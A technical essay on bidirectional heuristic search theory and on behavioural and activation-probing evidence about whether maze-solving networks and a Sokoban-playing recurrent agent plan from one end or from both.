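The lower bound lb(u, v) is the lowest cost that a path through u and then v could have, given the information available to the search. If lb(u, v) is below C\*, the two states form a must-expand pair, and the search has to expand u forward or v backward.

Suppose the search has found a path of cost 24. It has also reached u at a cost of 10 from the start and v at a cost of 10 from the goal. The heuristics estimate a cost of 10 from u to the goal and 10 from v to the start, so lb(u, v) = 20. An edge of cost 2 from u to v would complete a path of cost 22, and the search must expand u or v to rule out such an edge.

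The proof turns this worry into a construction. Suppose an algorithm stops without expanding either state of a must-expand pair. Eckerle and colleagues add an edge from u to v with cost

$$\max\left\{h_F(u) - g_B(v),\; h_B(v) - g_F(u),\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(C^* - g_F(u) - g_B(v)\big)\right\}.$$

The new path has a cost below C\*, and the first two terms make the edge's cost high enough that neither heuristic overestimates. The algorithm never examines the edge, so it runs exactly as before and returns a path that is no longer optimal.

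The proof covers deterministic algorithms that learn about the graph only by expanding states and that return optimal paths for every admissible heuristic. This must include inconsistent heuristics because the added edge can make a consistent heuristic inconsistent. BAE\* guarantees optimal paths only when its heuristics are consistent, so it can sometimes leave both states of such a pair unexpanded.

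### The least possible work

Chen and colleagues drew the pairs as a graph. Each state appears twice, once on the left for forward expansion and once on the right for backward expansion, and a line joins the two members of every must-expand pair. A search has to expand at least one member of every pair, so the states it expands form a vertex cover, which is a set of points that touches every line. The size of the smallest vertex cover is the least possible number of expansions. In one of their examples, a forward search alone needs four expansions, but two forward and one backward also cover every pair, for a total of three.

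Building this graph takes more work than solving the problem, so no program can look up the smallest cover beforehand. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, NBS, repeatedly picks a pair it has not yet dealt with and expands both states. At least one of the two belongs to the smallest cover, so NBS expands at most twice as many states as necessary to deal with the pairs. No algorithm of this kind can guarantee a better ratio, because on some tiny graphs one expansion at the correct end is enough, and the algorithm cannot determine beforehand which end that is.

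If every move costs 1, the smallest cover consists of all the forward search's must-expand states up to some depth $t_F$ and all the backward search's up to some depth $t_B$, where $t_F + t_B = C^* - 2$. Two states beyond these depths have g-values that add up to at least $C^*$, so they cannot be a must-expand pair. We can therefore find the smallest cover by trying every way of dividing the depth between the two searches, including the two in which one search expands nothing.

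### Twenty pancakes, two heuristics

Sturtevant, Shperberg and colleagues worked this out in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Bidirectional Heuristic Search* for a stack of 20 pancakes that takes 13 flips to sort. The usual heuristic for this puzzle, called GAP, counts gaps, which are pairs of neighbouring pancakes that are not consecutive in size. A weakened version ignores gaps involving the two smallest pancakes.

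| Heuristic | Forward only | Backward only | Best two-ended cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 1,859 | 2,666 | 1,860 |
| Weakened GAP | 1,672,402 | 819,651 | 776,458 |

With full GAP, every forward must-expand state lies within seven flips of the start. A backward search would need 2,512 expansions to make the first three of those states unnecessary. The best two-ended cover consists of the forward search's 1,859 states plus the goal, so searching from both ends saves no work.

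With the weakened heuristic, 259 forward states at depth 12 belong to must-expand pairs, but expanding just the goal backward removes the need to expand any of them. Similarly, expanding the start forward saves a purely backward search 93 states. The best division expands 85,014 states forward, down to depth 4, and 691,444 states backward, down to depth 7.

That is less than half the work of searching forward but only 5% less than searching backward. Most of the benefit in this example comes from choosing the right direction, and a solver would not know in advance which direction that is.

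The example also contradicts Barker and Korf's rule. About 60% of the states in each one-directional search lie in the first half, so under the rule the weakened heuristic counts as strong and A\* should outperform bidirectional search. But the two-ended cover is smaller.

### Critical states

What matters, then, is how many states lie far from the start but look close to the goal. Sturtevant and colleagues call these critical states. For a chosen depth k, a state is critical if

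$$g_F \geq C^* - k \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_F < C^* - g_F.$$

(The paper has > in the first condition, but its count of 259 for k = 1 requires ≥.) A backward search through the first k layers makes it unnecessary to expand any of these states. If they outnumber the backward must-expand states in those layers, adding the backward search takes less work than searching forward alone.

The definition uses C\*, so it cannot help anyone decide how to search. Sturtevant and colleagues therefore propose two measurements that take little computation. M1 is the percentage of states within a few moves of the goal whose estimates are wrong. M2 is the number of states that have low estimates but are far from the goal, divided by the number of states near the goal.

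In Towers of Hanoi, M1 can miss critical states that M2 detects. A common heuristic solves the large disks and the small disks as separate puzzles and adds the two move counts. Suppose the small disks are already on the goal peg and one large disk is a single move away. The estimate is 1, but the small disks have to leave the peg before the large one can go underneath. When the two groups of disks are equal in size, there are many such states, but few are near the goal, so M1 is low. M2 is high, and on its own it correctly predicts that a two-ended cover will usually be the smallest.

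The averages below are from their experiments. The mazes have corridors one square wide, and the heuristic for mazes and game maps is the distance on an open grid.

| Problem and heuristic | M1 | M2 | Problems where a two-ended cover is strictly smallest | Better single direction | Smallest cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pancakes, GAP | 26% | 4.9 | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| 12 pancakes, weakened GAP | 98% | 656.9 | 96% | 28,371 | 12,466 |
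| Hanoi, disks split 6 and 6 | 4% | 10.9 | 86% | 697,965 | 463,586 |
| Hanoi, disks split 2 and 10 | 0% | 3.9 | 2% | 152,421 | 152,384 |
| Game maps | 2% | 0.0 | 1% | 7,785 | 7,754 |
| Mazes | 50% | 1.9 | 90% | 49,257 | 31,193 |

In these tests, an M2 above 9 usually went with a smaller two-ended cover. Actual programs followed the same pattern. With weakened GAP, NBS expanded 9,528 states and A\* 32,134; with full GAP, NBS expanded 101 and A\* 30. (The version of NBS tested also uses the cost of the cheapest move, which is how it can expand fewer states than the smallest cover.)

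The mazes have a low M2, yet two-ended search wins on nine out of ten maze problems. Both measurements used a radius of 5, but a wall can make an estimate badly wrong beyond that distance. Sturtevant and colleagues acknowledge that critical states can lie outside any chosen radius. Low scores are therefore weak evidence against two-ended search, at least where walls are the main source of error.

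Improving a heuristic can also help single-direction search much more than two-ended search. On the pancake puzzle, replacing the weakened GAP heuristic with the maximum of four still weaker heuristics cut the number of states for the better single direction from 28,371 to 12,465, but reduced the smallest cover only from 12,466 to 12,188. Taking the maximum raises the lowest estimates, which removes critical states, and two-ended search was already avoiding most of those.

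Siag and colleagues later tested Barker and Korf's midpoint rule. In 19 of 20 Hanoi problems, and in all their 15-puzzle problems with the stronger heuristic, A\* expanded most of its states before the midpoint. BAE\* still expanded fewer states than A\* on every one of these problems, and its average on the Hanoi set was about a thirteenth of the average for the one-directional searches. The claim that a strong heuristic favours A\* is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it holds up better for algorithms that don't use consistency.

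### When one direction is harder

Uneven branching can favour either method. If the same direction is always cheaper, the best plan is to search in that direction only. Barker and Korf found this in peg solitaire, where forward search has consistently fewer choices. (The best solver they knew of was two-ended all the same, because the second search saved it from expanding many states with f exactly equal to C\*.)

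Searching from both ends limits the wasted work when the easier direction changes from problem to problem. Sturtevant and colleagues give the example of a drive from a city centre to a house in the country. Searching from the house takes less work, because a search from the centre has to go through the city's dense streets. A program that always searches forward will sometimes start at the harder end, whereas NBS never does more than about twice the necessary work. On the game maps in the table, where a two-ended cover was almost never smaller, NBS expanded only about a quarter more states than A\*.

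### Does Sokoban suit two-ended search?

Bush and colleagues call Sokoban "especially well-suited for bidirectional search" because the boxes and the targets give it obvious places to plan from at each end. They add that planning quickly matters because an early mistake can be permanent. The first reason shows that a backward search is possible, but whether it saves work depends on the features of the game.

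The rules do not fix the agent's position in the goal state, but this is a minor problem because the agent always ends up next to the box it has just pushed. A level with four boxes therefore has at most 16 final positions for the agent.

There are 24 ways to match four boxes to four targets. A search over whole boards can ignore the matching, because the boxes are interchangeable and all 24 matchings end in the same arrangement. A planner that builds a separate route for each box cannot ignore it, because until a box is matched to a target, a path growing forward from the box or backward from the target has no fixed endpoint. The simple heuristic that sends every box to its nearest target also handles matching poorly, since it may assign all four boxes to the same target.

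Searching forward by pushing and backward by pulling offer the same number of moves on average across all possible boards, because every push, undone, is a pull. But forward search wastes work on positions that can't be solved, while backward search wastes it on positions that can't be reached from the start. Which direction wastes more probably varies by level, so searching from both ends is a useful safeguard against choosing the worse one.

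Stuck boxes are the best argument for Bush and colleagues' view. Suppose the agent, late in a solution, pushes the last box into a corner one square from its target. The simple heuristic estimates the remaining cost as 1, but the true cost is infinite. The state is far from the start and looks close to the goal, so it is critical as long as its f-value is below C\*. A backward search never produces such a position. But a forward solver that recognises stuck boxes can assign these states an infinite estimate, so they no longer favour adding a second search. Two-ended search therefore probably suits Sokoban better when the heuristic is crude.

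All of these comparisons count expansions, which may be the wrong unit for a DRC. The network updates every square at every tick, whether or not a path is there, so considering fewer squares doesn't reduce its computation. Its constraint is the number of rounds of computation, with only nine convolutions per move. If a path grows by one square per convolution, a 16-square route takes 16 convolutions to grow from one end and 8 from both, so the network would finish during the second move in the first case and within the first move in the second. The saving is at most a factor of two, far less than the exponential saving in blind search, but a better heuristic would not remove it.

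### A solver that takes hints from a backward search

Bush and colleagues also point to an existing program, described in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham and Elidan, 2021). It trains one agent to pull boxes from the solved position and another to push them from the start. Both agents choose moves using a search tree and a weighted sum of features, such as the number of boxes on targets. The agents learned the weights from 155 beginners' levels.

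The backward agent has an easier task than a true reverse search because it gets its reward once every box is off the targets, wherever the boxes end up. It runs first on each level, and its sequence of positions then provides two extra features for the forward agent. One is the largest number of boxes that the current board has in common with any position in the sequence. The other is the number of boxes already packed in the order that the sequence implies, where the box that the backward agent pulled out last should go in first.

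On XSokoban, a standard set of 90 hard levels, the solver solved 88 levels with the hints and 60 without them. The overlap feature accounted for most of the improvement. In a version without the packing order or a feature for how walls and boxes divide the board, adding the overlap feature raised the number of levels solved from 55 to 82.

Training the forward agent on positions near the goal, without hints, helped only slightly. Shoham and Elidan attribute this to the two ends of a level requiring different behaviour. Near the goal the agent should push boxes onto targets, but early on it often has to push them away to clear a path. The trained weights are consistent with this explanation, since the forward agent learned to slightly penalize boxes on targets unless they followed the packing order.

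This is good evidence that information from the goal end helps in Sokoban, but weaker evidence that two-ended search does. The backward agent stops before the forward agent begins, their searches need not meet, and the solver doesn't try to find the shortest solution. The forward agent uses the backward positions as targets, much as a front-to-front heuristic would. Part of the benefit also comes from the packing order, which is unrelated to halving the depth of a search.

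### A measurement nobody seems to have made

Neither Barker and Korf's seven puzzles nor Sturtevant and colleagues' experiments include Sokoban, and there appears to be no published count of its must-expand pairs. Research on general-purpose planning programs, where bidirectional search has had some success, may contain an equivalent count.

The count looks feasible for the levels in the neural network studies. Four boxes fit on an 8×8 board in 635,376 ways, and the agent can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares, so each level has at most about 38 million states, and fewer with interior walls. One full search from each end would count the states at each depth, and trying every way of dividing the depth between the two searches would then give the smallest cover. Doing this for a few hundred Boxoban levels, first with the simple heuristic and then with one that recognises stuck boxes,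 would show how often a second search saves expansions and how much of the saving comes from stuck boxes.

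## Behavioural evidence and the rival algorithms it must rule out

The easiest evidence to collect about how a network plans is its behaviour, including what it does, how long it takes and what mistakes it makes. Researchers have used this evidence to show that DRCs play better with more computation, and to match one maze-solving network to a known algorithm fairly convincingly. But they have learned little from it about whether a network builds its plan from one end or from both, because several other algorithms would produce the same behaviour as bidirectional search.

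### Six ways to find a route

A network that solves mazes could be using any of at least six methods:

- Forward wave: the computation spreads outward from the start, one square per round, until it reaches the goal.
- Backward wave: the computation spreads outward from the goal until it reaches the start.
- Two waves: both waves spread at once until they meet, which makes this a bidirectional search.
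- Dead-end filling: each round erases every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. The squares that remain are the route.
- Path merging: the computation starts with the links between neighbouring squares and joins short segments into longer ones all over the maze, so a segment's length can double each round. Researchers have reported this in small transformers trained to find paths.
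- Learned rules without search: the network marks squares by recognising patterns that were common in training, and never extends or compares paths.

Learned rules are the hardest of these to rule out. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, a forum post about maze-solving networks, places memorised shortcuts and search on a continuum. According to the post, the two may be difficult to tell apart because crude rules can be enough to solve a maze.

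### What each method predicts on one maze

In one example, a corridor of 12 squares runs from the start S at square 1 to the goal G at square 12, so the route is d = 11 steps long. A dead end of three squares, x, y and z, branches off at square 4.

```
S  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10  11  G
         x
         y
         z
```

The predictions below follow from the definitions of the methods, not from measurements. They assume that information moves one square per round, as in a single 3×3 convolution, except in path merging, which needs direct connections between distant squares, like those in a transformer. A square is settled once its value stops changing.

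| Method | Order in which squares settle | Rounds until start and goal are linked | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward wave | 1 to 12, with the dead end in rounds 4–6 | 11 | d |
| Backward wave | 12 to 1, with the dead end in rounds 9–11 | 11 | d |
| Two waves | Both ends first, middle last | 6 | d/2 |
| Dead-end filling | z, y, x; the corridor never changes | 3 | Longest dead end |
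| Path merging | Short links everywhere, then longer ones | 4 | log d |
| Learned rules | Familiar patterns first | Fixed by the network | How familiar the maze is |

After five rounds of the two-wave search, the forward wave has reached square 6 and the backward wave square 7, so they overlap in round 6. Path merging doubles its maximum segment length each round, from 2 steps after the first to 16 after the fourth, so it needs four rounds to cover the 11 steps. In a 24-square corridor with the same dead end, either single wave would take 23 rounds, two waves 12, path merging 5 and dead-end filling still 3.

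Timing alone cannot distinguish one wave from two. A single wave that moves two squares per round takes as long as two waves that each move one square per round. The speed of a wave inside a trained network is unknown in advance, and in a DRC it could exceed one square per tick, because each tick has three layers and the encoder combines information from beyond the neighbouring squares. A search whose number of rounds grew logarithmically with distance would be easier to recognise, because doubling the distance would add only one round.

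A forward wave can also look like a two-ended search. When it reaches the goal, every square holds its distance from the start, but nothing yet distinguishes the corridor from the dead end. The computation then has to mark the route by tracing it back from the goal, which takes another 11 rounds. Because the marked route grows backward from the goal, someone watching both stages could mistake them for two searches. A backward wave needs this extra stage less, because it leaves each square with the direction of the next step, which the agent can follow.

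Two waves also don't give the agent an earlier answer at the junction. A single backward wave reaches square 4 in round 8. Two waves meet around squares 6 and 7 in round 6, but the result takes two more rounds to travel back to square 4, so it also arrives in round 8. The goal is eight squares from the junction, so no method that moves information one square per round can make the choice there depend on the goal before round 8. Even a DRC's pool-and-inject shortcut is unlikely to convey which branch the waves met on. Two waves do complete a line between the ends sooner, but an observer can see this only inside the network, not in the agent's choice of turn.

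Changing the maze distinguishes the methods better. The next table, also derived from the definitions, shows the effect of removing the start marker, removing the goal marker, or putting a wall at square 7.

| Method | No start marker | No goal marker | Wall at square 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward wave | Nothing spreads | Wave fills the maze; no route | Fills 1–6 and the dead end |
| Backward wave | Wave fills the maze; no route | Nothing spreads | Fills 12–8 |
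| Two waves | Only the backward wave spreads | Only the forward wave spreads | Both spread and stop at the wall |
| Dead-end filling | Erases 1 to 11, leaving the goal | Erases 12 to 2, leaving the start | Erases outward from the wall, leaving the start and goal |
| Path merging | Segments form; no route selected | Segments form; no route selected | Segments form on each side; none crosses |
| Learned rules | May still draw a typical route | May still draw a typical route | May draw through the wall |

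The wall is the most useful of the three changes. It stops a forward wave from reaching the goal and starting its trace back, so the goal side stays blank, whereas a bidirectional search still fills both sides. Path merging also produces segments on both sides, but they appear in the middle of each side as early as at the ends. Removing a marker is riskier because a network trained only on inputs with both a start and a goal may malfunction for reasons unrelated to its search method.

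Most of these predictions concern values inside the network. Some maze networks output a picture after every round, so an observer can watch part of the process. A DRC outputs only a move and a reward estimate, which gives an observer much less evidence.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested whether a trained DRC benefits from additional computation. They forced the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running on the same picture. The DRCs' success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%, while an LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports a similar gain of 4.7% from six such steps, with a slight drop beyond 16.

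These results are good evidence that the network builds its answer over time and often has to act before it has finished. They don't show which direction the search runs, because an unfinished search in any direction benefits from more rounds. Six steps add 54 convolutions, which is probably enough for a search spreading from either end to cross almost any Boxoban level. Learned rules could also benefit from more rounds, if later rounds apply them to the results of earlier ones.

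Levels that needed more thinking steps also had longer optimal solutions on average, as we would expect from all three wave methods. The number of steps did not track how many states A\* expanded on the same level, which the researchers took as a sign that the DRC works differently from A\*. It probably does, but this comparison is weak evidence against search, because A\*'s count measures its total exploration, whereas a DRC's thinking time would depend mainly on the length of its paths.

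Results on one large level suggest that the network does not spend all its thinking time extending paths. The researchers adapted the DRC to boards bigger than 10×10 and tested it with 2 to 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. It solved one level from the XSokoban set only with 128 steps. The largest XSokoban level it solved measured 13×19, or 247 squares, so a wave moving one square per convolution would cross any solved level in at most 247 convolutions. Sixty-four steps provide 576 convolutions. Unless its paths grow much more slowly than one square per convolution, the network was probably using the remaining time to revise its plan or coordinate several boxes. However, it solved another level with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more.

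### Pacing, and greedy play without it

The agent also gains computing time without being forced to wait. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* counted 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

Several experiments suggest that the agent walks in circles because the extra computation helps. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, researchers made the agent stand still just as a cycle was about to begin, for as many steps as the cycle had lasted. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for at least 30 steps, the median solution length in the training set. The researchers also trained new agents with a smaller penalty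 for standing still than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed roughly constant. The plan that probes decode from the network also improves faster during cycles than at other times.

The agent plays greedily when it doesn't have enough time to think. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking steps pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one example, it pushed the wrong box first, then blocked a third box from reaching its target while moving a second box to its own. With six thinking steps, it placed the second box first and solved the level.

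Pacing therefore shows that the plan is incomplete when the level begins, but not which part is missing. Waiting would be worthwhile if a forward wave hadn't reached the targets, if a backward wave hadn't reached the boxes, or if two waves hadn't met. The greedy mistakes are equally ambiguous, because a planner working from either end can settle on one box's route before finding that it conflicts with another's.

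A better test would lengthen a route while keeping everything else the same. Zig-zag levels come close to this. In them, the agent has to push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The adapted network solved every level up to 15×15 but none that were 16×16 or larger, however long it had to think. On the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route.

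A wave with unlimited time should cross a corridor of any length, so this result counts against a textbook wave, whichever direction it spreads. The signal that extends a path may weaken with distance. The limit could also come from the adaptation, because the DRC's normal output network works only on 10×10 boards and the researchers had to replace it with a simpler one that matched its choices 83% of the time in training. In either case, the limit doesn't show whether the plan grew from one end or both.

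### Matching a network's mistakes

The best behavioural test of a named algorithm uses mazes. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) introduced a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly, receives the original maze again on every pass, and outputs a picture of the route. It was trained on mazes measuring 9×9, including walls. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran it for 3,000 passes, and it solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99.

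That success could come from any correct algorithm, because every training maze had exactly one route from start to goal and all correct algorithms give the same answer on such a maze. Knutson and colleagues therefore added loops. Suppose the corridor above split into two lanes after square 7 and rejoined at square 11. A wave search would have to choose one lane. Dead-end filling would wrongly keep both, because no square in either lane has only one open neighbour.

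The network also kept the loops. Knutson and colleagues wrote a dead-end filling program and ran it on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The network's picture matched the program's on 98.8% of them, including some that both got wrong. These shared mistakes are the strongest evidence, since a network using a forward, backward or two-ended wave would be unlikely to make them.

Other evidence suggests the match is not exact. In all the training mazes, the start had only one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed it to have several, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would still have solved these mazes, because it never erases the start and removes the extra branches like any others. Accuracy fell further as the number of openings increased, and the mistakes were often in the start square or right beside it. The network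 seems to have learned something close to dead-end filling that also relies on the start being a dead end. The 98.8% figure supports the match only for mazes where the start has one open neighbour.

Exact matching can also miss a resemblance, because a single missing piece in a picture counts as a disagreement. A different maze network in the same study agreed with the dead-end filling program far less often, but its pictures usually looked like the program's with a few pieces missing.

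The algorithm a network learns also depends on its training data. When Knutson and colleagues retrained Bansal and colleagues' architecture on mazes that included even a few loops, its overall accuracy rose sharply, but it became worse at solving larger mazes, and they could no longer match its behaviour to any clear algorithm. Dead-end filling may have been the simplest method that worked on the original mazes. A result from one trained DRC may therefore not apply to another with different training.

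Knutson and colleagues say that the network "emulates" dead-end filling, meaning that its outputs match the algorithm's. They distinguish this from a stronger match, in which the network's intermediate steps follow the algorithm's. Showing that a network uses two-ended search requires the stronger match, because forward, backward and two-ended searches can all return the same path.

A network's outputs could still help identify two-ended search if that kind of search made a recognisable mistake. The first-contact rule, which stops the search as soon as the two sides meet, can cause one, but not in a maze where every step has the same weight and the search expands whole layers. Researchers would need puzzles with unequal step weights, or some other reason to expect a two-ended planner to fail differently from a one-ended one.

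### Watching a solution appear

Pictures of a network's intermediate outputs seem to offer the missing information about order, but the same picture often fits several methods. The forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* used such pictures to identify dead-end filling in a recurrent maze network, and the comparison by Knutson and colleagues makes that reading credible.

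In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that extra passes helped the networks solve larger ones. In one maze, the output after four passes showed two routes leaving the same endpoint, and after seven only the correct one remained. The earlier output could come from a search wave spreading along both branches before the network settles on one, or equally from dead-end filling that hasn't yet erased the second branch.

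In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained a recurrent convolutional network to choose the next step towards a goal. For each pass, they plotted how far the internal state at every square was from its final value, which directly shows the order in which squares settle. In mazes, the dead ends settled first and the route between the player and the goal settled last. Esteves and colleagues suggest that the network works inward from the dead ends.

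That resembles dead-end filling. Strict dead-end filling, however, leaves the route squares unchanged throughout, and in one maze their internal state was still changing after 90 passes. The network may have been computing something else along the route, or it may have left those squares undecided until the dead ends had settled.

The same architecture appears to use another method on an open grid, where Esteves and colleagues trained it to move vertically and then horizontally towards a goal. The network chose "up" by default, and a signal spread from the goal to the squares above it. If the player was above the goal, the signal eventually reached the player and changed the choice to "down". This looks like a backward wave, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which method a network learns.

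*TACIT* (Medeiros, 2026) makes a stronger claim based on pictures. It describes a transformer trained on a million pairs of unsolved and solved mazes. The model turns the first picture into the second in a series of small steps. Medeiros reports that it solves mazes "bilaterally", which here means that the whole route appears at once instead of growing from either end, not that two searches meet.

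In tests on 20 mazes, where t runs from 0 (the unsolved maze) to 1 (the solved maze), none of the route was detectable up to t = 0.68. On average, 24.8% of its pixels had appeared at t = 0.70 and 99.6% at t = 0.72. The beginning, middle and end of the route appeared together in all 20 mazes. Medeiros concludes that the model perceives the solution as a whole, and compares the sudden change to a flash of human insight.

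The training method offers a simpler explanation. Medeiros trained the model on straight-line blends of the two pictures,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_0$ is the unsolved maze and $x_1$ the solved one. A route pixel is white in $x_0$ and red in $x_1$, so in the blend it keeps its full red value while its green and blue values fall to 1 − t. Every route pixel therefore has the same shade of pink at any given t, wherever it lies on the route. If the model has learned to follow these blends, all the pixels will pass any fixed threshold for "red" at about the same time.

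A threshold of 30% for green and blue would produce almost exactly the reported pattern. At t = 0.68, green and blue are at 32%, so no pixels count as red. At 0.70 they are at the threshold, and tiny errors put some pixels above it and others below. At 0.72 they are at 28%, and nearly all the pixels count. This would also explain why the change came at the same moment in every maze. It also fits Medeiros's description of the pictures, which mentions a faint pink along the whole route before t = 0.3, long before the measurements detect anything.

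The pictures therefore probably show how the model repaints the maze, not how it finds the route. Each step runs the picture through eight transformer blocks, and the model could find the whole route there, by path merging or some other method, before any pixel looks red. Five steps gave almost the same overlap with the correct route as 100 did (0.969 against 0.973), as one would expect if the early steps already contained the answer. A simple test would be to look at the change the model predicts on its first step. If that change already contains the complete route, the search happened inside the transformer blocks, and only their activations or weights could show the order in which it ran. Medeiros leaves the study of those activations to future work.

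## Reading and editing plans in a Sokoban agent's activations

A DRC's activations might show the order in which it builds a route, which its moves do not. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to read a plan from the activations square by square, tracked it from tick to tick, and then edited it to see whether the agent's moves changed. The edits give strong evidence that the agent acts on these plans, but the evidence that the plans grow from both ends is weaker.

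### Two facts about every square

The researchers guessed that the network would represent two facts about each square of the board. One is the agent approach direction, the side from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the box push direction, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after a level ended. The values also change during play. If the agent will push one box to the right across a square and later push another down across it, the square's box push direction is "right" until the first push, "down" until the second, and "never" after that. A map of these values therefore shows only the next push at each square, even if two planned routes cross there.

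The smallest probes, 1×1, read a single position in a layer's cell state, the ConvLSTM's long-term memory. The 3×3 probes also read the eight neighbouring positions and have 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on about 107,000 moves from 3,000 episodes, then tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

Accuracy would be a misleading score, because the answer for most squares is "never". The researchers used macro F1 instead. For each of the five values, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

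$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so a probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2. The figures below are averages of the class scores that Bush and colleagues report. The last column shows a baseline probe of the same type, trained on the raw board.

| Fact and probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
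|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The larger window helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the network. Most of what the network represents about a square is therefore at that square's own position, which is why the decoded values can be drawn as arrows on the board and read as a plan. The baseline is weak, though, because a linear probe that sees nine squares could not trace a route across the board even when only one exists. The comparison shows that the network, rather than the probe, computed the plan, but it provides little evidence of how.

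Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained larger probes, which read a layer's whole cell state, to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes beat the raw-board baseline only slightly, despite having 64 times as many parameters as the 1×1 probes. The network seems to store a map of arrows rather than a sequence of actions. Such a map is compatible with any direction of search, since its squares can fill in from the box, from the target or in any other order.

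### How the decoded plans grow

On most boards, the box arrows form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets, often within the first few moves. The arrows for the agent's own path contain more mistakes, mainly where the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network computes the box routes first and then fits the agent's path to them.

In one of the researchers' main examples, a route extends backward from a target over the first few moves of a level. In another, a route extends forward from a box over successive ticks. (The paper's text swaps these two examples; this description follows the figure's caption.) A third shows several routes growing during the same tick, which is why they say the agent's method resembles "parallelized bidirectional search".

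The appendix adds five examples of forward growth and five of backward growth, all from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see. In one, a route grows out of the bottom-right box until it joins a piece that has grown back from the top-right target, as a two-ended search should. But the captions describe such a join in only two of the ten examples, and in the other eight the route grows from one end until it reaches the other. Most of the published pictures therefore show that the network can search in either direction, which is a weaker finding than two searches meeting on one route.

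Some of the pictures show the plan after every tick, while others show it only once per move. The network applies nine convolutions between moves, so pictures taken once per move can miss most of a path's growth.

Plans also change when a route turns out not to work. In one level, the first decoded plan sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This short route is impossible because the box would block the corridor and the agent could not get behind it for the next push. Over the following ticks, the network replaces it with a longer route. In another level, the plan at first sends two boxes to the same target, although one of them cannot reach any other target. By the fifth tick, the network has assigned the other box to a different target.

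To test revision more directly, Bush and colleagues changed some levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan switched to another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched in only three of five. They conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. A planner that accepted the first route it found would behave this way, but five hand-picked levels are too few to establish how common the behaviour is.

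Box planning does not seem to depend on the agent's position. With no agent on the board, the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels the plan later faded. "Forward" in these experiments therefore means forward from the boxes, not from the full position as in a textbook search. The network also planned routes for five or six boxes after training only on levels with four.

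### More ticks, longer routes

Bush and colleagues next held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 ticks before its first move. They decoded the plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent later did. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's path and the boxes' routes. So the network was improving its plan while the board stayed the same, but the average does not show whether it was extending paths or choosing better among existing ones.

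A set of corridor levels comes closer to isolating path length. A box and a target are at the far end of a corridor with one entrance. A second target is on the entrance square, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent has to push the box aside instead, but nothing near the agent indicates this.

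The researchers built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed the following number of thinking steps:

| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed | Ticks in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 14 | 3 | 9 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 in one place, but the levels had corridors of 6.)

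Each additional four squares took one more step, a rate of about 1.3 squares per tick. A steady rate fits a spreading wave better than path merging, whose time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The estimate is rough because it rests on four lengths and counts only whole steps.

The decoded plans show the wave's direction. In five examples with 14-square corridors, the agent's planned path extended from the far box back towards the entrance. Once the path reached the entrance target, the plan for the nearby box changed from blocking the corridor to moving out of the way. This is the best evidence in the paper that the agent uses computation time to extend a path, but the path grows from only one end, and it is the agent's walking route rather than a box's route. As with the junction in the 12-square maze, a second wave from the agent would not have helped it choose sooner.

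### Forcing the long way round

To find out whether the agent uses its plans, Bush and colleagues edited them by adding a 1×1 probe's weights for a value, such as "left" or "never", to the cell state at a square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + \alpha\, w_k,$$

where $g_{x,y}$ is the cell state at the square, $w_k$ is the probe's weights for value k, and α sets the strength of the edit (1 in the main experiments).

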